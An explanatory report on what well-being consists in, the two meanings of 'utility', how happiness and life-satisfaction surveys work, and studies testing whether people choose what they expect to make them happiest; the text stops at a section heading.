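# What people aim at, and whether happiness or life satisfaction is the right thing to maximise

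## What could be maximised, and the questions to keep apart

Well-being is what is good for a person in itself, rather than as a means to something else. Money is a means. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what is good in itself, and have proposed pleasure, friendship, knowledge and getting what one wants, among other things. Economists built much of their theory around a related word, "utility", and psychologists now ask large samples of people how happy or satisfied they are. Anyone who wants to maximise well-being, their own or other people's, has to choose a quantity to raise, which this report calls their target. They may believe the target is the whole of well-being or use it only as a practical stand-in. The main candidates are happiness (the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience), life satisfaction (a person's overall judgement of how their life is going),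 the fulfilment of desires, and a list of several goods.

The job a person would choose can differ from the one they think would make them happier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked survey respondents in the United States about two jobs. One pays $80,000 a year, with reasonable hours and about 7.5 hours of sleep on a work night. The other pays $140,000, with unusual hours and only around 6 hours of sleep. The jobs are the same in almost every other way. Most respondents said they would choose the job they thought would make them happier, but some did not. Both groups could claim to be following the advice to "take the better job", because "better" could mean the job they would choose or the one that would make them happier.

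Suppose the person choosing wants the most happiness. She has to estimate how her hours will feel and decide whether to maximise their total or their average. Six hours of sleep leave her 18 waking hours, and seven and a half leave 16.5. If sleep counts for nothing and her waking hours are pleasant on balance, the shorter night gives her about 9 per cent more time in which to be happy. Leaving aside what the extra $60,000 buys, tiredness would have to make her average waking hour more than about 8 per cent less happy before the well-paid job gave her a lower total. If she wants the highest average, any drop makes that job the worse choice.

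If her target is life satisfaction, she instead has to predict how she will judge her life as a whole, considering the salary, the paid-off debts, the lost sleep and her earlier hopes. She could rate her life higher in the second job and still feel worse on most mornings. If her target is the fulfilment of her desires, she needs to know what she wants and how strongly, and her feelings matter only as far as she has desires about them. If her target is a list of goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, pay and sleep are not on the list, so she has to work out how each job would affect the goods that are, for example whether she could still see her friends if she worked while they slept.

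### Two meanings of "utility"

An economist might say that the person will choose the job with more utility. This claim has two possible meanings, and one of them implies nothing about how she will feel.

The older meaning of utility comes from Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Bentham defined utility as the property by which an object tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", which he treated as equivalent for this purpose. On his account, a thing is in someone's interest when it adds to her total pleasure or reduces her total pain. His fourth chapter says that the value of a single pleasure or pain, to the person herself, depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness. Certainty and nearness matter only for experiences still to come, so the happiness in a stretch of life is roughly the intensity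 of each moment added up over time. The economist William Stanley Jevons still used this measure in the nineteenth century, in *The theory of political economy*, and wrote that economists "must undoubtedly accept" what Bentham had laid down.

Pleasures and pains are hard to measure, however, and harder still to weigh between one person and another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, this is why economists turned to preferences, which they could infer from what people chose. The word "utility" stayed and its meaning changed. The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, gives the modern definition: utility is the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. For any two options A and B,

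u(A) > u(B) if and only if she prefers A to B.

It follows from the definition alone that people's preferences maximise utility. If someone prefers the $140,000 job, we can assign it the number 2 and the other job the number 1. The numbers 900 and 0.3 would do just as well, since only the order counts. She still maximises utility if she expects the job to make her tired and miserable but prefers it because she wants to put her brother through college. So does a person who takes the other job to get more sleep, or a hermit who seeks out discomfort. The exceptions are people whose preferences do not form an order, for instance because they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no three numbers can match. Anyone who takes "people maximise utility" for a discovery about happiness has confused the modern meaning of utility with Bentham's.

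A refinement of the modern meaning makes the slip easier. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that, if a person's preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, outcomes can be assigned utilities so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. These utilities do more than rank outcomes. If u is one such scale, any other scale that represents her preferences in this way must have the form a·u + b, with a positive, so the ratio between two differences in utility stays the same, as the ratio between two temperature differences does in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A scale with this property is easily read as an amount of well-being.

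Suppose someone is indifferent between the $80,000 job for certain and an even chance of either the $140,000 job or no job. If no job scores 0 and the $140,000 job scores 10, the $80,000 job must score 5. That need not mean it does her half as much good as the $140,000 job would, compared with having no job. Kenneth Arrow saw in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes, that one could equally square the scores and describe the person as maximising the expected value of their square root. The scores are then 0, 25 and 100. The predicted choices are all the same, but the $80,000 job now scores a quarter as much as the $140,000 job. Her choices between gambles reflect both how good the outcomes are for her and how she feels about risk, and the choices alone do not separate the two. John Harsanyi, another economist, held that these numbers do express how much importance people attach to their goals.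 Broome thinks the word "utility" misled Harsanyi, although Broome grants that there is a much better argument for the same conclusion.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, gave the two meanings separate names. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a decision or, as economists usually define it, a numerical summary of a preference ranking. Experienced utility is how good or bad an episode feels while someone lives through it, added up over time. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argued that the two often differ because people make systematic errors in forecasting their own experience. They explored whether economic appraisal could be based on experienced utility instead.

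### What the surveys ask

Researchers learn about happiness and life satisfaction mostly from questionnaires, and the wording determines which of the two a figure describes. The family name for all these self-reports is subjective well-being. The common questions are these:

| Subject of the question | Wording or content | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" | 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely) |
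| The ladder of life | The respondent pictures a ladder from the worst to the best possible life for her, and names the step she stands on now | 0 to 10 |
| Happiness overall | How things are these days, "taken all together" | Very happy, pretty happy or not too happy |
| Feelings in the past week | Whether she felt happy much of the time | Yes or no |
| Feelings yesterday | Whether she experienced a named feeling, such as enjoyment or worry, during a lot of the day | Yes or no |

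Respondents judge their lives when they answer the satisfaction and ladder questions, and report their feelings when they answer the questions about yesterday and the past week. But a yes or no answer about feelings records nothing about intensity and very little about duration, and Bentham's sum needs both. The question about happiness overall, from the US General Social Survey, has "happy" in its answers, but a respondent who takes everything together is closer to summing up her life than to describing her mood. Benjamin and colleagues treat questions of this type as intermediate between judgement and feeling.

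A measure's name is a poor guide to what it measures. The World Happiness Report, an annual publication from the University of Oxford, Gallup and other partners, ranks countries only by their average answer to the ladder question, pooling three years of surveys with roughly 1,000 respondents per country in most years. The report also covers positive and negative emotions, but they do not affect the ranking. Finland came first in 2026 because Finns place their lives high on the ladder, though Scientific American reported the result under the usual description of "happiest country". Aaj TV's *World's happiest country?* presented that result alongside another ranking, based on a different question, which Indonesia leads. Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction* presents the same ladder answers under another name, although the ladder question mentions neither happiness nor satisfaction.

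The World Happiness Report gives three reasons for preferring the ladder to reports of emotion. Answers to it are more stable, they differ more between countries, and they reflect the circumstances of a person's life, whereas emotions mostly reflect the events of the day. These are good reasons for using the ladder to compare nations. Somebody deciding what to want for herself needs a further reason, because a score could be stable and vary between countries even if she had no reason to raise her own.

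### Three theories of what is good for a person

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three kinds, following *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the British philosopher Derek Parfit.

Hedonism is the theory that well-being consists in happiness alone. On this view, health, money and friends benefit a person only through the pleasure they bring or the pain they prevent. In Bentham's version, the simplest, one pleasure counts for more than another only if it lasts longer or is more intense.

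On a desire theory, well-being is getting what one wants. A woman who wants to write a great novel is better off if she writes one, but merely believing she has written one does not fulfil her desire. Versions of the theory differ over which desires count: those of the moment, global desires (desires about one's life, or a part of it, as a whole), or desires formed with full knowledge of the facts.

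According to objective list theories, several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person even if she neither wants nor enjoys them. The list can also include pleasure. Some defenders think everything on the list is good for the same reason, for example that it perfects human nature, while others see no need for a common reason.

Life satisfaction, the target most familiar from official rankings, has no place of its own in this scheme. The philosopher L. W. Sumner based a theory of well-being on it in 1996, but it is disputed whether such a theory is a fourth kind or a form of desire theory. The scheme has other weaknesses. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a theory has to answer two questions, which things are good for people and what makes them good. A hedonist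 and a desire theorist could agree that only pleasant experiences benefit people, but the hedonist would say this is because they are pleasant, and the desire theorist would say it is because people want them. This disagreement matters to someone choosing a target only when the two theories recommend different things, as they do when people want something unpleasant.

### A fact, a value and a measurement

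What people aim at is a question of fact about their motives and choices, and surveys and experiments provide direct evidence on it. What is good for them is a question of value. Counting their choices can't settle it alone, because a whole population could chase status and be no better off for getting it. What can be measured is a practical question about questionnaires, costs and errors. An answer to one of these questions supports an answer to another only with an extra premise, which writers on the subject often leave unstated.

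Bentham's opening lines join the first two. He wrote that pleasure and pain "point out what we ought to do" and also determine what we shall do. The second claim is psychological hedonism, the view that people always pursue what they expect to give them the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The first is a claim about value, and some readers have taken Bentham to derive it from psychological hedonism. But a person could accept either claim without the other. For example, happiness might be the only thing worth having even if people keep pursuing something else.

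Economists take a similar shortcut. Broome observes that they usually assume a person prefers one option to another exactly when it is better for her, and he sees two ways to justify this. One is to hold that her good consists in satisfying her preferences, which is a desire theory and needs a philosophical defence. The other is to suppose that she forms her preferences by working out what is better for her. That is a claim about her psychology, and it may be false even if some quite different theory of well-being is true. According to Benjamin and colleagues, researchers who use survey answers as a proxy for utility also make a factual assumption, that people make the choices they think will maximise their subjective well-being.

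Questions of measurement can also get mixed up with questions of value. Pleasure is hard to measure, which was a reason to study preferences but not evidence that preferences are what matters. The World Happiness Report has a similar gap between its account of value and its measure. It says that health, wealth and relationships are good because "they help us to feel good", which is close to hedonism, but it ranks countries by how people judge their lives and leaves feelings out. The two positions are compatible if people who rate their lives higher also feel better over time. Only data can show whether they do, and how reliably.

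### The steps in choosing a target

Anyone who wants to maximise well-being, whether they are choosing between the two jobs or writing a national budget, has to make several decisions, and may make them without noticing.

1. She decides whose well-being is at stake and over what period. The higher salary may look different if her children count, or if she thinks of a career and not of next year. Some philosophers also hold that a life that improves is better than one that declines, even when both contain the same total, and on that view adding up the years leaves something out.
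2. She asks what well-being consists in. If she cannot settle on one theory, she can give each a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1.
3. She states whether the target is the whole of well-being or a stand-in. A hedonist who tracks life satisfaction is relying on a link between the two, and should be able to say what evidence would break it.
4. She picks a measure, down to the wording of the question and the time at which someone answers it.
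5. She chooses a rule for combining the readings. The waking hours in the job example gave different answers for a sum and an average, and a government has to combine different people's scores as well.
6. She ranks her actual options by the target and by at least one rival. If both put the same job first, she can take the job and leave the theory unsettled. If they disagree, she has to return to the question of what well-being consists in.
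7. She decides beforehand what would make her give the target up, for example a rising satisfaction score in years when she sleeps badly and has stopped seeing her friends.

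## Testing whether people choose what they expect to make them happiest or most satisfied

To test whether people try to maximise their happiness or life satisfaction, researchers need to know what people expect to make them happy or satisfied, not what actually does. Someone who wants only the most satisfying life, and who thinks the $80,000 job with more sleep would satisfy her more, will choose that job. She may be wrong, but satisfaction was still her aim. If she chooses the $140,000 job while expecting it to satisfy her less, she either has another aim as well or was kept from acting on this one, perhaps by a weak will.

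The two jobs come from a survey in which Benjamin and colleagues relied on this reasoning. The survey had 13 scenarios, starting with the jobs, and 2,699 respondents: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. The telephone respondents heard only the job scenario, while the patients read six scenarios and the students ten. For each scenario, most respondents said which option they thought they would choose and which would be better for their subjective well-being. The wording of the second question varied. Some patients said which option would make them more satisfied with life, others which would give them a happier life as a whole, and others which would make them feel happier during a typical week. The students compared the options for their "own happiness", either in life as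 a whole or in the few minutes after choosing. Only the typical-week and few-minutes wordings come close to measuring happiness in the sense of pleasant experience.

Some scenarios came from earlier research on well-being, such as a choice between a 45-minute drive to work with rent at 20 per cent of income and a 10-minute drive with rent at 40 per cent. Others offered a choice between a more fun option and a more dutiful one. For example, a driver five minutes from a concert sees a truck hit a parked car and drive off, and has to decide whether to call the police and wait. Four scenarios resembled decisions that students had listed as the most important of their last day, month, two years or whole lives. One scenario, a choice between an apple and an orange as a free snack, was a check on the method, because little is at stake apart from enjoyment and the two answers ought to match.

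### How often the answers agreed

Across all the data, people said they would choose the option they expected to be better for their well-being 83 per cent of the time. That is high, but with only two options, the two answers would match about half the time even if they were unrelated. The rate also varied a good deal, as the students' answers show. The figures below are percentages and leave out students who expected no difference in happiness.

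| Choice between a first and a second option | Same option in both answers | Would choose the first, though the second would make them happier | Would choose the second, though the first would make them happier |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep, or more income | 75 | 1 | 23 |
| A favourite musician's concert, or a friend's birthday dinner | 78 | 7 | 15 |
| A higher salary, or a lower one that beats colleagues' pay | 84 | 14 | 2 |
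| Posthumous fame as an artist, or more income | 75 | 8 | 17 |
| An apple, or an orange | 95 | 2 | 3 |
| Two hours a week of library work, or a $15 fee | 81 | 14 | 5 |
| Staying up with friends, or going to bed | 77 | 17 | 6 |
| A family Thanksgiving, or saving the $500 fare | 83 | 5 | 12 |
| A selective but isolated college, or a sociable one in a city | 75 | 22 | 3 |
| An interesting internship, or a boring one that helps a career | 62 | 3 | 35 |

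The patients' answers matched 81 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the scenario, and the telephone respondents' answers about the two jobs matched 92 per cent of the time. Benjamin and colleagues suspect the telephone figure is high partly because a scenario is harder to follow by phone, so more people gave the same answer twice.

If the mismatches were mistakes in answering, they should run about equally in both directions, as they do for the apple and the orange. In most of the other scenarios they are lopsided. Nearly all the students whose answers about the two jobs differed would take the better-paid job, though they expected to be happier with more sleep. A sense of duty explains some mismatches, such as those of students who would keep a promise to a friend when they expected to be happier at the concert. But it can't explain the patients' answers about the damaged car. Twelve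 per cent would drive on to the concert despite expecting to be happier if they stopped, and only 7 per cent would stop despite expecting to be happier if they drove on.

*Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2010), the working-paper version of the study, reported that most respondents gave mismatched answers in at least one scenario, though very few did so in half of them or more. The 83 per cent is therefore not the share of people who maximise their well-being. The rate also depends on how the researchers set the stakes. Some patients answered several versions of the artist's choice, between $40,000 a year with lasting fame and a commercial career at one of four salaries. When the commercial career paid $42,000, only 3 per cent gave mismatched answers, compared with 17 per cent at $80,000. Across the four salaries, 24 per cent gave mismatched answers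 at least once. Someone who seems to care only about her happiness at one salary might give some of it up at another.

### Life satisfaction came closest to choice

How closely patients' predictions matched their choices depended on the wording of the well-being question. In Denver, Benjamin and colleagues gave each of the three wordings to a separate group of about 165 patients. Predictions and choices didn't match 11 per cent of the time when patients predicted their life satisfaction, against 17 per cent for each of the two happiness wordings. Patients also marked how sure they were, from "possibly" to "definitely", so the researchers could calculate how much of the variation in choices the predictions accounted for. The share was 65 per cent for life satisfaction, 59 per cent for a happier life as a whole and 55 per cent for feeling happier in a typical week. Only the difference between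 life satisfaction and feeling happier in a typical week was statistically significant.

The students' predictions about the few minutes after the choice accounted for practically the same share of the variation in their choices (37 per cent) as their predictions about life as a whole (39 per cent). These results don't support the explanation that life satisfaction predicts choices better because people who consider their whole lives count the future as well as the present.

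On this evidence, life satisfaction is a better proxy than happiness for what people choose, but this may be because the life satisfaction question is vaguer. It ended with the words "all things considered". A patient who took that phrase seriously would have weighed her salary, her friends and her obligations, as she also does when she chooses. She would then have answered nearly the same question twice, and we would learn little from the agreement about whether she is after a feeling of satisfaction. A question about feelings in a typical week leaves more out, so its answers can differ from people's choices more often.

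### What else people choose for

To find out what else mattered, Benjamin and colleagues had the students compare the options in each scenario on 11 other aspects of life, including health, romance, social status, control over their lives and sense of purpose. They then estimated how well each aspect predicted choice when the others were held constant. The students' predictions of their own happiness alone explained 38 per cent of the variation in choice. The other 11 aspects together explained 21 per cent, and adding them to predicted happiness raised the share explained only from 38 to 41 per cent.

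A one-point difference in predicted happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a 0.46-point difference in choice, on a six-point scale. The next largest figures were 0.12 for sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and for the family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status. Health and status predicted choice about equally well when the researchers left happiness out of the calculation. When they included it, the figure for health fell to zero, while the figure for status hardly changed. Taken at face value, this means the students wanted health because it would make them happy, and wanted status whether or not it would.

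These numbers are reliable only if students used the scales in the same way for every aspect and the list left out nothing important. They also depend on the layout of the questionnaire. In one version, students went through all ten scenarios three times, giving their choices on one pass, their predicted happiness on another and the other aspects on the last. Benjamin and colleagues report that in this version the figure for happiness dropped to 0.31 and, with the aspects in one of two orders, the figure for purpose rose to 0.27, which almost closed the gap. People may make their answers match when the questions are next to each other.

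The other aspects also mattered more for more important decisions. In the choice between an apple and an orange, predicted happiness accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in choice, and the other aspects added 2 percentage points. In the choice between internships, predicted happiness accounted for only 24 per cent, and the other aspects added 13 points. All four scenarios modelled on students' important decisions were among those in which predicted happiness accounted for the least variation. Someone deciding what to maximise in life presumably cares more about important decisions, even though most of a person's decisions may well be more like choosing between an apple and an orange.

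Only 7 per cent of the students described their mismatched answers as a mistake, and 23 per cent said they would regret the choices. To check for weakness of will, the researchers also asked many respondents which option they would *want* themselves to choose. This differed from what they thought they would choose in 28 per cent of cases, but the main results held when the researchers excluded those cases. Some people evidently value things beyond their own happiness even when they think about it calmly. In a follow-up, 9 per cent of 209 students said they would be happier born in 1950 but would choose to be born in 1990. Only 1 per cent gave the opposite pair of answers.

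### Money, and prices inferred from well-being

In seven of the scenarios, people chose between more money and something else: sleep, friends, family, free time, a short commute, fame or earning more than their colleagues. In all seven, more people said they would choose the money than said it would make them happier or more satisfied. Benjamin and colleagues point out that this matters for a common method in economics, in which researchers put a price on something nobody sells, such as quiet, by comparing how much it adds to people's reported well-being with how much extra income adds.

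Suppose that living away from an airport goes with 0.2 more points of life satisfaction, and an extra $10,000 a year with 0.1 more points. Quiet then appears to be worth $20,000 a year. But if income carries 50% more weight in people's choices than in their satisfaction scores, and quiet carries the same weight in both, they would give up only about $13,300 a year for quiet. The $20,000 figure is right if the aim is to maximise satisfaction, in which case people give income too much weight when they choose. If the aim is to give people what they want, that figure overstates the value of quiet by half. The two figures can differ this much even if people usually choose the option they expect to satisfy them more, because the price depends on choices between nearly equal options, and the agreement may come from easier choices.

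The finding about money might depend on asking the same people both questions. A respondent who sees a question about happiness next to one about choice may try to be consistent, or may assume that the researchers want two different answers. Benjamin and colleagues therefore asked 569 patients only one of the two questions for most scenarios, and asked 201 students only one in the first part of their survey. Between the groups, the share who would choose an option and the share who expected more well-being from it differed by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 when the same people had answered both questions.

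For the two jobs, the gap between choice and predicted satisfaction appeared among both patients and students. Among the patients, 44 per cent would take the higher salary, but only 34 per cent expected it to make them more satisfied. Among the students, the figures were 66 and 46 per cent. The students were also more likely to choose saving the Thanksgiving fare than to predict that it would make them happier. But the patients showed almost no gap between choice and predicted life satisfaction when more money meant living farther from friends or having a longer commute, and the students showed none for the library work or the artist's career.

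Apart from the one about sleep, the two largest imbalances in the table reversed when separate groups of students answered the two questions. For the internships, 61 per cent expected to be happier with the boring one and 50 per cent would choose it. For the colleges, 16 per cent expected to be happier at the sociable one and 29 per cent would choose it. Each group had only about 100 students, so chance could explain the internship result, though it is less likely to explain the college result. Comparing groups also cannot show how many individuals would depart from their own predictions, because mismatches in opposite directions cancel out. Still, the main evidence that people put extra weight on money is the trade-off with sleep, and the 62 per cent agreement on internships, the lowest in the table, is weak evidence for any argument.

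### Improvements that people decline

Researchers can also find out what people aim at by asking about the lives they already lead. *Do People Seek to Maximize Their Subjective Well-Being?* (Fleurbaey and Schwandt, 2015) reports an online survey of 2,632 people in the United States. Each respondent first rated their life satisfaction, their place on the ladder of life or their recent emotions. They then said whether they could make any changes that would raise their score and, if so, why they had not made them.

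The test rests on a simple model. Let U stand for how well a person's life achieves her goals. It depends on things such as her health, her income and her children's prospects. Let S be the score she gives in the survey. S will depend on many of the same things, perhaps with different weights, and possibly on others that have nothing to do with her goals. The score *tracks* her goals if

S = f(U), where f is an increasing function.

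This means S and U rank her possible lives in the same order, but f need not be a straight line. One improvement in U could raise her score from 4 to 7, and a second of the same size could raise it only to 7.5.

Benjamin and colleagues instead treat a person's well-being as one of the things she cares about, alongside purpose and status. Luis Rayo and Gary Becker likewise treat happiness as one argument of the utility function. Fleurbaey and Schwandt find this unrealistic for life satisfaction. They argue that people don't ordinarily care about their score in a survey, but work it out on the spot from the things they do care about. Emotions are different, since a person can want to feel cheerful before any researcher asks her about it.

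If S tracks U, and a person has already arranged her life as well as she can by the standard of U, no change within her power will raise S. Fleurbaey and Schwandt compare her to a shopper who has already picked the basket she likes best within her budget. The shopper can spend more on food by spending less on other things, but she can't become more satisfied with the basket as a whole. So if someone knows a feasible way to raise her score and declines it because of her other goals, her score and her goals must rank her options differently.

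At first, between 53 and 67 per cent of respondents could think of a change that would raise their score, depending on which measure they had answered. After reading a list of areas of life, such as health, family and work, 65 to 78 per cent could. Only 34 to 39 per cent of respondents said that at least some of these changes would be easy to make. Most of this group said either that they had wanted to make the change but until recently could not, usually for lack of money or time, or that they did not know why they hadn't made it. The rest, about 12 per cent of the whole sample, said that other goals were more important. Fleurbaey and Schwandt call them non-maximisers, and conclude that close to 90 per cent of people seek to maximise their subjective well-being.

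### Why 90 per cent is an upper limit

That 90 per cent combines the roughly 63 per cent of the sample who reported no easy change with another 25 per cent who reported one without putting other goals first. These respondents did not say they were maximising anything, and Fleurbaey and Schwandt accept that the figure is only an upper limit on the share of people whose scores track their goals.

One reason is that two different rankings can put the same option first. Suppose a woman could stay in her town, move to the coast or move abroad. By her goals, staying is best, the coast second and abroad third. By her life satisfaction, staying is best, abroad second and the coast third. She stays, and truthfully reports that no change would raise her satisfaction score. The survey counts her as a maximiser although S does not track U. Her choice would show the difference only if staying became impossible,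 because she would then move to the coast even though she would be more satisfied abroad.

In the revised version of *Do People Seek To Maximize Their Subjective Well-Being –and Fail?*, Fleurbaey and Schwandt (2016) add that some people may not maximise at all, but settle for a life that is good enough. These people might also fail to think of improvements. Others may have made their big decisions long ago for reasons that had little to do with their own satisfaction. For example, a father of four who wanted a large family whatever it did to his mood cannot now choose to have two children. Fleurbaey and Schwandt reply that he would keep making smaller decisions with the same priorities, such as how much of the weekend to spend with the children, and that the survey should pick these up. Their reply is plausible for children and careers, but less so for decisions that leave no related choices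 to make later.

The survey may also count too many people as non-maximisers. A person may answer the life satisfaction question with the past few months in mind but try to maximise her well-being over her whole life. For example, a student might be more satisfied this month if she went out more, but stay in to study for her exams. The survey would count her as putting other goals first, even if all she wants is a satisfying life over the next 60 years. The survey is therefore better evidence of whether people maximise their *present* well-being than of whether well-being is what they ultimately want.

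### Who declines, and for what

The share of respondents who put other goals first was 10.6 per cent for life satisfaction, 11.7 per cent for the ladder and 13.3 per cent for emotions. Fleurbaey and Schwandt take this to mean that life satisfaction is closest to what people try to maximise, which agrees with the Denver results. But the difference between the highest and lowest figures is under 3 percentage points and is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, so chance could produce a gap this large in almost one survey in ten even if the measures were equally close to people's goals. The order stayed the same when the researchers reclassified changes that respondents had called easy but that plainly were not.

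The emotions measure also differed slightly in kind, as it consisted of four yes-or-no questions about whether the respondent had felt happy, enjoyed life, felt depressed or felt sad for much of the past week. A change could count as an improvement if it helped with only some of these. Someone who cared a great deal about enjoying life but didn't mind some sadness might turn down a change that would only make her less sad, and she would still count as a non-maximiser. This could explain part of the already small gap.

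People who put other goals first mostly named personal ones. Fleurbaey and Schwandt report that 37 per cent of the non-maximisers mentioned family or a partner, 19 per cent their job, 19 per cent their finances and 9 per cent education or personal development. Fewer than 1 per cent mentioned politics, activism or volunteering. About 16 per cent of people under 40 were non-maximisers, compared with between 6 and 8 per cent of those over 60, who presumably have fewer dependants and less of a future to invest in. So a good part of the 12 per cent consists of people who want well-being for their relatives or their later selves. They are a counterexample to the claim that people maximise their own present well-being, but not much of one to the claim that well-being is what people want.

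In the revised paper, Fleurbaey and Schwandt also found that the non-maximisers had higher well-being, which they call a paradox. The non-maximisers' life satisfaction averaged 7.45, against 6.75 for the maximisers, and their places on the ladder averaged 7.41 against 6.52. On the four questions about emotions, they scored 3.47 out of 4, against 3.05. Accounting for age, sex, education, employment and income shrank the difference only slightly.

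Fleurbaey and Schwandt offer several explanations. One is that people whose lives are going well can give up some satisfaction for their children or careers, while people who are struggling need all they can get. This fits the finding that only about 7.5 per cent of unemployed respondents were non-maximisers. Another is that the sacrifices increase satisfaction, either because helping others is rewarding or because earlier sacrifices have brought benefits by the time of the survey. A third is that cheerful, sociable people may both feel better and think more about others. The researchers could not separate these explanations and suspect that all of them contribute. A survey at one point in time cannot show that anyone would become happier by caring less about their own happiness, and if the first explanation is right, they would become less happy.

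### Real decisions and mistaken predictions

The choices were hypothetical, so respondents did not actually lose sleep or earn money. People might say they would visit their family but decide against it when they had to pay the airfare. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that real choices can also be a poor guide to preferences, for example when temptation or social pressure leads someone to choose an option she does not prefer.

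According to Fleurbaey and Schwandt, the same group later compared the residencies (hospital posts where new doctors train) that medical students chose with the students' predictions of which would be better for their subjective well-being. The two differed by a small but statistically significant amount, often because students were considering a partner. The online survey found something similar about family. Because the residency choices had real consequences, this result also makes it less likely that the earlier mismatches arose only because the scenario choices were imaginary.

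Paul Frijters followed people in Germany and Russia over several years in a 2000 study, which Fleurbaey and Schwandt summarise. Germans who were dissatisfied with one part of their lives were more likely to intend to change it, and more likely to have changed it later. The pattern in Russia was weaker. People who maximise satisfaction would behave like this, but so would people who act only when some part of life becomes bad enough to bother them. Frijters's data are also the only evidence here from outside the United States, since both surveys sampled Americans. More than a third of the American non-maximisers gave family as their reason, so the share who decline to maximise their own satisfaction could be much higher in a country where people feel stronger obligations to their relatives.

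Self-reports have their own weaknesses. Of the 964 people who named an easy change that would raise their score, none named a change to do with morality. Fleurbaey and Schwandt suggest this might be because naming one would mean admitting they had done something wrong. They also noticed that about a third of the people who had given themselves 10 out of 10 could think of an easy way to improve. These people had apparently not considered this until the survey raised it, so it is hard to believe they had been maximising their score.

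All the comparisons between choice and prediction are also limited because predictions can be wrong. A man who takes the $140,000 job because he expects it to make him more satisfied counts as a maximiser even if it makes him miserable. A woman who takes it for her family's sake, expecting to be less satisfied, may end up more satisfied than she expected. Fleurbaey and Schwandt argue that this matters less than it seems when choosing what to maximise. If people buy things because they wrongly believe that buying will satisfy them, the respectful response is to tell them what the evidence shows, since they wanted satisfaction. It would be perverse to conclude that their goal was shopping. But the same evidence would not change the mind of someone who already expects the higher-paid job to make her somewhat less happy and takes it anyway.

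## Whether a person has one internal objective, and how well she knows it

Someone who takes the $140,000 job while expecting to be happier in the other one may still be maximising something. If her preferences are consistent, she maximises utility in the modern sense, which is only a summary of her choices. A stronger claim is that some quantity inside her, such as an anticipated feeling, determines what she does. If that quantity is happiness, people who report choosing against their own happiness are wrong about themselves.

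Reinforcement learning, a theory of how people, animals and machines learn from rewards, has three quantities that someone could take for happiness. The *reward* is how good the present outcome is. The *value* of a situation is the total reward to expect from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less. The *prediction error* is the difference between how good things turn out and how good the learner expected them to be. Learners choose actions for their value and use prediction errors to correct their estimates of it. If happiness is the reward, a person who maximises value is maximising her happiness over time. If happiness is the prediction error, it helps her learn what is valuable, and she need not be trying to increase it.

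### Happiness in a gambling task

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people each make 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, participants rated how happy they were at that moment. They started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not rise. It went from 60 to 54 out of 100, a difference that could easily be chance.

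A formula based on recent events predicted the ratings better than earnings did. Happiness after trial t is

H(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j),

where each sum runs over the trials j from 1 to t. CR is the sure amount, if the person took it. If she gambled, EV is the gamble's average outcome and RPE is the prediction error, the actual outcome minus that average. The terms for the option she passed up are zero. The baseline is w₀, and the other weights show how strongly each kind of event affects her. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the influence of older trials. At the average γ of 0.61, a win five trials ago has 8 per cent of the effect of a win just now.

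*Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 50 people. On a happiness scale from 0 to 1, the average estimates were 0.60 for the baseline, 0.14 per euro for sure amounts, 0.06 for expectations, 0.15 for prediction errors and 0.81 for γ. With these numbers, a person on her first trial would have the following ratings.

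| Choice and result | Calculation | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a sure €0.50 | 0.60 + 0.14 × 0.50 | 0.670 |
| Gambles on €1 or nothing, and wins €1 | 0.60 + 0.06 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50 | 0.705 |
| Gambles on €1 or nothing, and gets nothing | 0.60 + 0.06 × 0.50 − 0.15 × 0.50 | 0.555 |
| Gambles on nothing or losing €1, and gets nothing | 0.60 − 0.06 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50 | 0.645 |

In the last two rows she neither gains nor loses money, but she is happier when the alternative was a loss. Each extra euro she expects adds 0.06 to her happiness when she chooses and takes away 0.15 when she sees the result. Low expectations therefore make good surprises more likely but the wait less pleasant. In a further experiment, Rutledge and colleagues hid the outcomes of half the gambles and found that choosing a gamble with good prospects made people happier even if they never learned the result.

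The basic pattern has held up well. In a phone version with 18,420 players, all three weights were positive in each of 92 groups of 200 people. In the replication, the weights were again positive and prediction errors still mattered more than expectations. The formula accounted for an average of 54 per cent of the variation in a person's ratings, compared with 47 per cent in the original study.

It is less clear that surprise is what matters. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues compared the formula with eight others and found that it fitted best for only about a quarter of participants. For a fifth, the best fit was a simpler formula that included outcomes but not expectations. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reanalysed the phone data and found that accumulated reward predicted happiness almost as well as the original formula did, with an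 average correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.60. They point out that players' average expected winnings were close to zero, so a good outcome was nearly always also a good surprise.

### Whether people choose for the feeling

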